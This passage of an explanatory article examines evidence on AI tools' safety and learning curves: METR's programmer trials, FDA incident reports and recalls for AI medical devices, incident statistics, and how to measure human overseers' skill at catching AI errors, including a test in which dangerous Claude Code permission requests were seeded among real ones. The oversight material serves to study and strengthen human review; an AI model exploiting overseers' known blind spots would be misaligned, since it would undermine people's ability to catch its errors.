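Users also learn not to give the tool tasks it fails at. The failures then disappear from the data even though nobody has fixed them. If a later update does fix them, users may never find out, much as a worker in the Marvin game might keep pressing the button for blue squares.

### Were METR's programmers still learning?

The METR trial measured time instead of incidents, but its result raised the same question about inexperience. The 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, an AI code editor, and Anthropic's models from early 2025. Each programmer worked both with and without AI, as each ROLARR surgeon did both operations, so differences in general skill cannot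 explain the result.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed down about as much as the rest, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the tool does not explain the slowdown. The slowdown was also similar when the researchers left out up to the first eight tasks that each programmer did with AI. This second check is weaker, because the programmers averaged only 8.5 such tasks each. With the first eight removed, most of the remaining tasks must have come from the few programmers who did the most.

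Becker and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how many hours the programmer had spent using Cursor, and found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. The only programmer known at the time to have more than 50 hours worked about 25% faster with AI, which looked like evidence that long practice helps. After publication, a second programmer told the researchers they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this programmer down, and adding their tasks to the group reduced its average speedup to about zero.

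The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against the idea that a few hours of familiarisation would have removed the slowdown. It is much weaker evidence about slow learning. Tasks took two hours on average, so 50 hours is about 25 tasks, and prostate surgeons were still improving after many more operations than that. The only evidence beyond 50 hours comes from two people with opposite results. Even a consistent speedup with AI among heavy users would be hard to interpret, because they might have become slower at working without it.

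The programmers' own estimates suggest another reason practice may not have helped. They thought AI was saving them time, so they had no reason to change how they used it. Someone who never finds out a tool is slowing them down can use it for hundreds of hours without learning when not to use it.

### Better models, more practice or different tasks?

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can carry out a whole programming task. METR (2026) reports data from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial:

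| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But between the trials, the models improved, the programmers gained experience, and the people and tasks in the sample changed. The 19% figure covers all 16 original programmers, while the 18% figure covers only the ten who came back.

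Comparing the returning programmers with the new ones does not cleanly isolate the effect of practice, even though both groups worked in the same period. The difference is 14 percentage points in favour of the returning programmers, but the published intervals imply that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in three. The groups also worked on different kinds of projects, and many new recruits had probably used AI a good deal in their own work.

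The changes in the sample are a bigger problem. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose someone's tasks all take about the same time without AI, and AI halves the time for 30% of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true average saving is 15%, but if the person withholds the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find no saving.

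Other problems made the results less certain. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some programmers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI for them, and one finished no tasks of this kind. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the results and found speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and programmers, compared with 6% overall.

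METR thinks that AI probably speeds up programmers more than these figures suggest, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much. That seems right, since most of the known selection effects lower the measured speedup. The trial cannot show how much of the improvement since early 2025 came from learning. Selection may also get worse as programmers gain experience, because those who have learned to rely on a tool are the least willing to give it up for a trial. METR is considering having each programmer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would make it harder for them to withhold particular tasks, but METR expects that it would deter even more people from taking part.

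### Do long-standing users get better results?

Usage records avoid the problem of refusals. In Anthropic's February 2026 survey, the gap in success between people who had been users for at least six months and newer users was about 5 percentage points. Because all the conversations took place within about a week, improvements in the models over time cannot explain the gap.

But the people who leave could account for the whole gap, even if nobody learned anything. If half of all newcomers succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, their average is 70%. Once two thirds of the weaker half have given up, the remaining users average 75%, a gap of 5 points.

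The adjustments do not show how much of the gap comes from selection. The gap was smaller among users doing the same narrow kind of task, so long-standing users seem to choose kinds of work that succeed more often. But if they also bring harder versions of each task, the remaining gap understates their advantage. To measure learning, Anthropic would need to follow the same people from their first conversations onward, including those who leave.

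Knowledge of the subject may matter more than time spent with the tool. In the Claude Code study, 15% of sessions by apparent novices at the task had a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by users who seemed at least moderately skilled. Anthropic compared sessions of similar value and type. However, Claude rated both the users' skill and the sessions' success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. Anthropic also does not know what happened to the work afterwards.

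### Separating practice from assistance

Experiments in which people work alone first and then with AI have a related problem, because practice at the task could explain any improvement. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) tested this using data from 667 people who answered some multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning alone, and then others with one of two older language models. Their accuracy rose by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

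In another version of the experiment, randomly chosen people answered a second set of questions alone before they got the AI. The researchers could then model three phases: working alone, working alone after practice, and working with AI. People did slightly worse in the second phase, so practice does not explain the gains with AI. The drop suggests that they were getting tired.

In this model, "practice" refers to practice at answering questions. Everyone used the AI only in the final phase, so the experiment cannot show whether people get better at working with it. Testing this would require at least two phases with the AI, preferably with the same AI model and equally hard questions.

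The study does separate the model's errors from the users' errors. Riedl and Weidmann estimated how often someone who would have answered correctly alone gave a wrong answer with the AI:

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's own answer is wrong | 31% | 58% |
| Person is misled, when the AI is wrong | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Harm from wrong AI answers | 3.1% | 7.5% |
| Harm although the AI was right | 5.6% | 4.8% |
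| Total harm | 8.6% | 12.3% |

The third row is the product of the first two. It corresponds roughly to the term $e(1-c)$ in the equation for harm per use, and the fourth row to $i$, the errors that people introduce themselves. (The second row is lower than the share of errors people missed, because it leaves out questions they would have got wrong anyway.)

GPT-4o did less harm almost entirely because it gave fewer wrong answers. People resisted wrong answers from both models about equally well, so in this experiment the better model did not make them noticeably more gullible. But most of the harm with GPT-4o occurred when the model was right, and a more accurate model would not prevent that. The researchers could work this out because they knew the correct answer to every question and had tested each model on its own. An ordinary incident log includes neither the correct answers nor the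 results of such tests.

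## What early incident rates can and cannot show

Regulators' databases have the same gaps as an ordinary incident log, but people still use them to judge AI tools. A recent example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The system had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and has received at least 100 since. The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people, two of whom allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

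### From eight reports to a hundred

Eight reports in three years is 2.7 a year, and 100 in about four years is 25 a year. Chance alone is a very unlikely explanation. Even allowing for the small number at the start, the yearly rate probably rose more than fourfold. But a count of reports depends on more than the device:

$$\text{reports} = \text{operations} \times \text{incidents per operation} \times \text{reports per incident}$$

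Suppose that after 2021 surgeons used the system four times as often, each incident led to 50% more reports, and incidents per operation rose by 50% because more of the surgeons were new to the system. Reports would then rise ninefold (4 × 1.5 × 1.5) even if the AI never made an error. But Tom's Hardware, a technology site, wrote in a headline that adding AI "saw malfunctions rocket from eight to 100".

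The most important missing number is how many operations used TruDi in each period. The FDA's database doesn't include this count for any device. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that without such a denominator nobody can compare the safety of two products. The same is true of two versions of one product.

Incident counts also depend on reporting habits. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of a single incident, and many reports arrive late. MedTech Dive describes a study of about 4.4 million device reports from 2019 to 2022, in which manufacturers filed only 71% on time and 9% more than 180 days after the event. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for over half of the late reports, so a change in one company's habits can greatly alter the record for its devices. Late reports were more common for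 high-risk devices than low-risk ones (22.4% against 6.9%), according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. TruDi changed owners in 2024, and the new owner may report differently. News coverage and lawsuits can also prompt more reports.

The surgeons may have changed too. If the AI features attracted surgeons who had never used TruDi, the average experience of its users would have fallen. Inexperience with the system is a poor explanation for the two strokes, because the same surgeon performed both operations and had consulted for Acclarent since 2014, and at least $135,000 of the consulting fees related to TruDi. But the first operation took place in June 2022, within a year of the announcement, so the AI features may still have been unfamiliar to the surgeon.

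Case mix could have shifted in either direction. Software that makes planning easier might encourage surgeons to attempt harder operations, or it might attract surgeons who mostly do routine ones.

Finally, an investigator would need to know what the AI did in each case. Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* describes two new features that use machine learning to help with planning and navigation. According to Reuters, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the reported injuries, however, allegedly involved the system giving the wrong location for the surgeon's instrument. A summary of tests on the system's second version, available from Innolitics, indicates that this version located instruments by electromagnetic tracking.

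In September 2023, customers received a correction notice because the system could display the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The FDA warned that this could cause a leak of the fluid around the brain or damage to the base of the skull. It listed the cause as "Software Design Change", which may not have involved the AI. The AI may still have contributed to the other incidents, since mislabelled anatomy could also mislead a surgeon about how close an instrument is to an artery. Determining whether it did would require the scan, the AI's labels, and the displayed and true positions of the instrument for each operation.

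Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between TruDi or its AI and the injuries. It said the reports showed only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. Acclarent denies the allegations in two lawsuits over the strokes and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra is right that a report does not establish a cause, but the reports also lack the information needed to rule the AI out.

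Other makers have given similar replies. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that its own review found only one missed event. It attributed some of the reports to "user confusion" and some to problems with the display of data, but declined to explain each case fully. Another report alleged that software made by a Samsung Medison subsidiary had mislabelled fetal body parts on ultrasound scans. Samsung Medison said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

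### A growing user base

New users can keep an incident rate high even if every user improves. Suppose that each person uses an AI tool 100 times a month, and has incidents in 1.0% of uses in the first month and 0.2% after that. An organisation starts with 1,000 users, and the number doubles every month until growth stops in the fifth:

| Month | Users | New users | Incidents | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
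| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 4,800 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 8,000 | 0 | 1,600 | 0.2% |

While the number of users is doubling, half of them are always new, so the pooled rate stays halfway between 1.0% and 0.2%. A manager who looked only at months two to four would see incidents doubling while the rate stayed flat, and might conclude that nobody was learning. In month five, incidents fall by two thirds. If the developer had released an update that month, people would probably credit the update for the drop, although the model's error rate never changed.

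More generally, if the number of users multiplies by $g$ each month and nobody leaves, a fraction $1 - 1/g$ of them are new, and

$$\text{pooled rate} = 0.2\% + 0.8\% \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

At 10% growth a month ($g = 1.1$), the pooled rate is 0.27%. A slowdown in growth can therefore hide a large increase in risk. Suppose an update doubles everyone's risk, to 2.0% for new users and 0.4% for the rest, just as monthly growth slows from 100% to 10%. The pooled rate falls from 0.6% to 0.55%, so the update appears to have slightly reduced risk.

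Readers could make the opposite mistake with TruDi and blame the AI for incidents caused by surgeons' inexperience with the system. One of the lawsuits alleges that Acclarent's president wanted to add AI "as a marketing tool". If the marketing attracted surgeons who were new to the system, incidents per operation could have risen even if the AI's output was perfect.

Staff turnover permanently keeps the pooled rate above the plateau. If 10% of users leave each month and new ones replace them, the rate settles at 0.28% instead of 0.2%. The rate also depends on how much each group uses the tool. If the number of users doubles every month and experienced users use the tool three times as often as new ones, the pooled rate would be 0.4%, compared with 0.6% if both groups used it equally often.

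Calculating the rate separately for new and experienced users solves most of this problem. In the table's example, the two rates would be 1.0% and 0.2% in every month that had both kinds of user. Both would double after the harmful update. Comparing this month's beginners with last month's also holds experience constant, although later adopters may differ from early ones.

### When there are few incidents to count

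Splitting the records this way leaves fewer incidents in each group, and a small group may have none. If the true incident rate is $p$, the chance of no incidents in $n$ independent uses is $(1-p)^n$. A tool that causes incidents in 1% of uses therefore has a $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, chance of causing none in 300 uses.

Statisticians usually treat one in 20 as the cutoff for ruling a rate out, so a clean record of 300 uses is compatible with any rate up to about 1%. The general rule is that no incidents in $n$ uses leaves room for a rate of about $3/n$. If there have been some incidents, the upper limit is higher:

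| Incidents in 300 uses | Observed rate | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

Beginners in the growing organisation had an incident rate of 1.0%. If experienced users have no incidents in 300 uses, it is still just possible that they are no safer than beginners. Suppose the old way of working leads to incidents in 0.5% of cases. An equally risky tool would have a 22% chance of going 300 uses without an incident. Showing that experienced users do better than the old way would take about 600 uses without an incident, and showing that their rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500.

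These limits assume that somebody records every incident. If people record only half of them, the true rate could be as high as about 2% even when a log of 300 uses shows no incidents. The limits also assume that the uses are independent, so 300 uses by ten people provide less information than 300 uses by 300 people.

### What the reports show about causes

Larger databases contain more incidents, but this helps only if they also contain reliable information on causes. Australian researchers examined 266 reports to the FDA from 2015 to October 2021 about medical devices that use machine learning. They divided the events into problems with the device and problems with how people used it:

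| | Events | Events that harmed a patient | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device problems | 248 | 33 | 13% |
| Use problems | 18 | 10 | 56% |

Use problems were 4.2 times as likely as device problems to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7), but they were much rarer, so device problems still accounted for 33 of the 43 events with harm.

The ratio of 4.2 describes reported events and may not hold for use errors in general. Manufacturers have to report malfunctions that could cause serious injury even if nobody gets hurt, but they may never hear about a harmless use error. Suppose there are 1,000 device faults and 1,000 use errors, and 50 of each harm someone. If people report all the harmful events, 30% of the harmless device faults and 4% of the harmless use errors, then 15% of the reported device faults and 57% of the reported use errors will involve harm. Use errors would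 appear almost four times as likely as device faults to cause harm, even though the true rates are equal.

The label "device problem" also covers failures outside the model. In 203 of the 248 device problems, the device failed to capture any data, mostly for mechanical reasons such as broken parts or machinery that moved unexpectedly. One breast scanner product accounted for 184 of all 266 events. An algorithm's error was the main cause of only 25 events. We can therefore learn little from these figures about how often AI misleads a doctor.

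The researchers assigned each event to a single main cause, even when more than one thing had gone wrong. In one event, a user who was planning radiotherapy at home on a small laptop accidentally clicked a function that moved the target. A later review missed the change, and the patient received radiation in the wrong place. The researchers classed this as a use problem, but a different screen design or a better review could also have prevented it.

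Manufacturers, who have an interest in what the reports show, filed 241 of the 266 reports. Users stopped potentially harmful errors in only 11 events, but this count does not give a reliable estimate of how often users catch errors, because caught errors are among the least likely to be reported.

Babic and colleagues examined a later and larger set of 943 reports, covering devices the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. The location of the event was missing from every report, the date from 32%, and the reporter's occupation from 30%. They also write that 73% lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional, though their counts give 65%. Without the date, nobody can match an incident to a software version or work out how long the operator had been using the device. The database also does not track how many events were due to user error.

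Even the information in the reports can mislead. Both deaths in the 943 reports involved people who used a blood glucose monitor, but neither caller indicated that the monitor was responsible. The same monitor had 231 malfunction reports, many of which described user mistakes, such as inserting an expired test strip. A platform that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts.

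A long incident record may also mean that a company reports diligently. Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, tells manufacturers, "If in doubt about whether to report an incident, report it." Conversely, doctors who find an AI tool useless may ignore it, and nobody will file a report.

Under-reporting makes early incident rates even less reliable. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study of summary reports, in which a manufacturer groups several events together. The FDA had said it ended this practice in 2019, but it continued to allow it through exemptions it never made public. In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer identified no problem with either the device or its use, and in 38% it selected "insufficient information" for the device problem. Another 11% of reports wrongly gave the number of events as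 one, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

The study covered medical devices of all kinds, and AI devices may differ. But the same gap appears in the FDA's counts of device problems in reports from June to October 2026. The category for events with no identified device or use problem was the third most common. It had 71,178 entries, about seven times as many as "Computer Software Problem".

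### Recalls in the first year

Recalls are better evidence of a fault than single reports, because someone has decided that the device needs correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled a total of 182 times. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of FDA clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors.

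The 43% is the share of recalls that came in a device's first year, not the share of devices recalled in that year. It may be too high, because many of the devices were new, and a device that has been on sale for 18 months can't have had a recall in its third year. But the team used a method that allows for short follow-up to estimate how many devices would get through each period without a recall. By these estimates, about 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, 1.6% a year in the second and third, and under 1% a year in the fourth and fifth. So the risk does seem to be highest in the first year.

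This pattern is some evidence that early incidents are not all due to inexperienced users. Devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled (odds ratio 2.8), which suggests that some faults were present from the start and that testing might have found them. The decline after the first year may be partly due to manufacturers finding the worst faults early. The study also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so it would miss faults that developers fixed through those updates.

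A more recent study seems to link recalls to problems with how people use the devices. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled, typically about 15 months after authorisation. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). Adjusted for other factors, the hazard of recall was 3.3 times as high for devices with a reported usage problem (95% credible interval 0.97 to 10.7).

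The paper concludes that use-related problems "most often triggered recalls", but its data do not show this. Ren and colleagues recorded whether anyone had ever reported a usage problem with a device, not whether that problem led to the recall. Some problems may have come to light during or after the recall. Usage problems were also barely more common among the recalled devices (12 devices) than software problems (11) or output problems (10).

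### Choosing the number that fits the decision

An organisation can decide whether to keep using a tool today without knowing what caused its incidents, by comparing the tool's total harm per use with that of the old way of working. In the growing organisation, the pooled rate of 0.6% in months two to four is worse than the old way's 0.5%. People suffer that extra harm whether the model or the users are responsible, so a hospital with a sudden rise in injuries should act without waiting for a learning-curve analysis. The comparison should also account for severity, because one stroke may outweigh many minor delays.

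The plateau is the number to use in deciding whether the tool is worth having in the long run. Here it is 0.2%, less than half the old rate. But few AI devices have good evidence of long-run value, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, partly because most reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product.

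To decide how to introduce the tool, the organisation needs to know how many extra incidents occur while users learn. Each new user has an average of 0.8 extra incidents in the first month (100 uses at 1.0% instead of 0.2%), so 1,000 new users have 800. Adding users more slowly spreads these incidents out, but prevents them only if the organisation uses the time to supervise beginners or improve their training. If supervision stopped half of the extra incidents, it would prevent 400 per 1,000 new users.

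| Decision | Number needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue using the tool now? | Total harm per use | 0.6%, against 0.5% for the old way |
| Keep it in the long run? | Plateau | 0.2%, against 0.5% |
| How to introduce it? | Cost of learning | 0.8 extra incidents per new user |

The answers can conflict. In month four, the organisation has good reason to keep the tool but add users more slowly. If growth slowed to 10% a month, the pooled rate would fall to 0.27%, well below the old rate.

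### Does harm during learning count against the product?

One argument for discounting this harm is that every new tool causes some harm while people learn to use it, including tools that turn out much better than what they replace. People learned the old tool years ago, so a comparison that includes only the harm from learning the new one favours whatever is already in use. In the example, the new tool leads to 9,400 incidents over the first four months, when the old way would have led to 7,500. By the end of the fifth month, the total is 11,000 with the new tool and 11,500 with the old way, and the difference grows every month after that.

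The harm that occurs while users learn also depends on how an organisation introduces the tool. As described earlier, new surgeons with mentors could become proficient in the arterial switch without worse outcomes for their patients. If one hospital trains its staff and another does not, the second hospital's extra incidents are at least partly its own fault. Attributing them all to the product would give hospitals less reason to train their staff.

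However, the people harmed in the first four months do not benefit from the incidents that the tool prevents later. Learning may also never end, since staff leave and updates can make old knowledge wrong. If an update every two months returned all users to the 1.0% rate for a month, the long-run average would be 0.6%, and the tool would never become safer overall than the old way.

Many device-safety specialists would treat a predictable use error as a design fault. On this view, a manufacturer should expect people to be tired, hurried and new to the device, and design it so that likely mistakes do little harm. US reporting rules partly reflect this view. According to Babic and colleagues, the rules list both user error and inadequate design among the possible factors in a reportable event, so blaming the user does not remove the duty to report.

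In the 266 events that the Australian researchers examined, five people checked their hearts with a home device and received a reading of "normal sinus rhythm" while they were having a heart attack. The device detects irregular rhythms but cannot detect heart attacks, as its label states, so the manufacturer attributed the events to use errors. But all five people made the same mistake, and at least one delayed going to hospital because of it. A warning on the label is a weak safeguard for someone with chest pain who has just received a normal reading.

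Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical diagnostic tool that reports a patient's risk as log odds. A value of 0.2 means a 55% chance of disease, but a doctor could easily read it as 20%, even though the model is working correctly. Doctors might eventually learn to convert the numbers with practice, but the tool would be much safer if the developer displayed a percentage.

Blaming design for users' mistakes can go too far, because almost any mistake looks predictable once it has happened. A manufacturer can't prevent every error, and some safeguards make a tool slower or less useful. A reasonable test is whether many unrelated users make the same mistake and whether a practical change would have prevented it. By this test, the heart monitor's reassuring message looks like a design fault, while a single user's decision to ignore clear instructions may not be.

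Incidents that occur while users learn a tool should also count when an organisation chooses between products. If two tools' incident rates both plateau at 0.2%, but one causes 0.8 extra incidents per new user and the other 0.1, the second is the better product. But projecting the first month's rate into the future would wrongly assume that users never improve.

A manufacturer that blames early incidents on inexperience should have to meet the same standard as LACC's critics, by defining "experienced" in advance and showing that experienced users do at least as well with the new tool as with the old one. Medtronic's explanation, "user confusion," does not meet that standard. Even if it is correct, it doesn't show whether the confusion fades with practice or whether a clearer display would have prevented it.

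## Measuring the skill of the people who oversee an AI tool

A manufacturer that blames "user confusion" makes a claim about people's skill, and so does a company that promises human review of its AI's output. Incident rates cannot test either claim, because they also depend on how often the model errs. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and the overseer, the person who checks them, catches 60%, so 20 errors get through. A better model then makes only 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, but the overseer now catches 30%, so 7 get through. Incidents have fallen by 65% even though the catch rate has halved. The organisation may not notice the decline until a bad update raises the number of errors to 50 again and 35 get through instead of 20.

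Counting overrides, the outputs that the overseer rejects or changes, does not help much in measuring skill. Suppose this overseer also overrides 10% of the first model's good outputs. That makes 125 overrides, 30 of them real errors and 95 false alarms. Someone who rejected one output in eight without reading any would also have 125 overrides, but would catch only about six errors.

### Ability and willingness to object

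Signal detection theory separates two things that a catch rate combines. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell bad outputs from good ones, and the threshold is how much suspicion they need before they object. The theory assumes that every output arouses some suspicion and that bad outputs arouse more on average. Suspicion varies around both averages in bell curves of the same width. If $H$ is the catch rate and $F$ is the false alarm rate, the share of good outputs that the overseer objects to, then

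$$\text{sensitivity: } d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \text{threshold: } c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. With the first model, the overseer's sensitivity is 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. Someone guessing at random would have a sensitivity of 0. The threshold is −½ × (0.25 − 1.28) = 0.51. A positive threshold means the overseer leans towards letting things pass.

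With the better model, the catch rate falls to 30%, but the reason depends on the false alarms:

| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Threshold | Overrides per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 125 |
| Better model, overseer less able | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 102 |
| Better model, overseer more reluctant | 30% | 2% | 1.53 | 1.29 | 23 |

Seven errors get through in both of the last two rows. In the second row, the overseer has lost half of their ability to tell good output from bad, and training in what errors look like might restore it. The overseer in the third row still has that ability and could catch 60% of errors again by objecting more readily. That would catch three more errors but raise about 80 more false alarms, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does.

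### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists have often found a pattern like the one in the third row when the thing people are looking for becomes rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rarer, people's thresholds rose sharply, but their sensitivity did not clearly change. Radiologists and security officers did not clearly differ from novices.

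Setting a higher threshold for objecting is partly a sensible response to a better model. With the first model, 30 of the overseer's 125 objections were right, or 24%. If the overseer kept the same habits with the better model, only 6 of 105 would be right. An overseer whose objections are wrong 94% of the time will learn to object less often. People may also stop looking for errors sooner when they expect to find none. Catch rates will therefore tend to fall as models improve, even if nobody becomes less capable.

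The true size of the effect is uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that studies with small shifts went unpublished. More than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Nearly all of this research involves searching pictures, and the effect may be different when people read a contract or a program for mistakes.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the threshold rose more when people learned after every case whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so constant feedback may not help overseers if the output is nearly always fine.

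### Known errors among real ones

A seeded error is a known error that someone places among real outputs to test whether an overseer finds it. Airports, which have the most experience with this method, use software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume work. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the inserted threats.

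Seeding can also make people better at the task. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for the letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. Mixing in 50 extra displays that contained a T, each followed by feedback, significantly raised the share of Ts that students found in the original displays, without clearly increasing false alarms. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and not from the feedback alone.

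But when students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved mainly on whichever letter the researchers had seeded more often. Eye tracking showed that they had started looking towards shapes that resembled that letter, rather than lowering their threshold or inspecting more items. If an organisation seeds only invented citations, its overseers may become good at finding those but no better at finding a wrong dose.

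Seeded errors can also look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's images, and 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. The screeners had just spent an hour learning about such flaws, so they would probably notice fewer at work. Still, a screener who spots the insertion can score well without being good at spotting weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners, compared with 12% here. The figures come from different tests, but the gap is a reason not to assume that seeded scores carry over to real threats.

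A hit rate also does not measure false alarms, so a screener who searched every bag would score perfectly. In an earlier experiment that the same paper describes, bursts of frequent targets improved detection but increased false alarms. The organisation should therefore also include outputs that it knows to be good and score any objections to them.

Seeding errors also changes the vigilance it measures. If the model makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and the organisation adds 50 more, the overseer encounters six times as many errors and will probably catch a larger share of them than without the seeding. The improvement is real while the seeding continues, but a month's trial does not show how well people will check after it stops.

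Catch trials also add work. In the letter experiment, the extra displays added a fifth to the workload, and students took about 8% longer to decide that an ordinary display had no target. Someone also has to write realistic errors and make sure that a missed one never takes effect. The money this takes might do more good elsewhere. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

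### How many seeded errors a pass takes

Anthropic has tried seeding errors among Claude Code's requests for permission to run commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Because each person saw only one seeded error, the test measured the skill of the group but not of any individual.

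The LC-CUSUM can judge one person, since it assumes that an operator is not competent until the evidence says otherwise. Suppose that an adequate overseer misses 20% of seeded errors and an inadequate one misses 50%. The formulas given earlier then produce scores of +0.47 for a catch and −0.92 for a miss, or roughly +1 and −2. With a limit of 10 in these simpler units, ten catches in a row are enough to pass, and each miss cancels up to two catches. For overseers whose catch rate stays constant, the results are:

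| True catch rate | Average number of seeded errors before passing | Chance of passing within 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21 | 98% |
| 65% | 70 | 48% |
| 50% | 728 | 5% |

About 50 seeded errors per person are therefore enough to tell good overseers from poor ones, but not from middling ones. If an overseer checks 50 outputs a day and one in 100 is a seeded error, collecting 50 takes 100 working days. At one in 20 it takes 20 days, but the more frequent seeded errors change the overseer's behaviour more. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 60% to 30% in the opening example, an organisation would need about 40 seeded errors before the change of model and 40 after.

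The seeded errors should be of the kinds that the current model makes, which may change with each update. They should also include errors that earlier overseers missed, because a set built only from caught errors would be too easy.

### When people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Experiments on it usually work like a seeding test, and in some of them experienced people resist the bias better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced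 radiologists, the drop was from 82% to 46%.

Their experience was in reading mammograms rather than in working with AI. A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The trial included a seeding test, in which one randomly chosen group received advice with serious errors inserted and the other received advice without errors. The group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, puts the drop at 14 percentage points, from 84.9% in the group with error-free advice.

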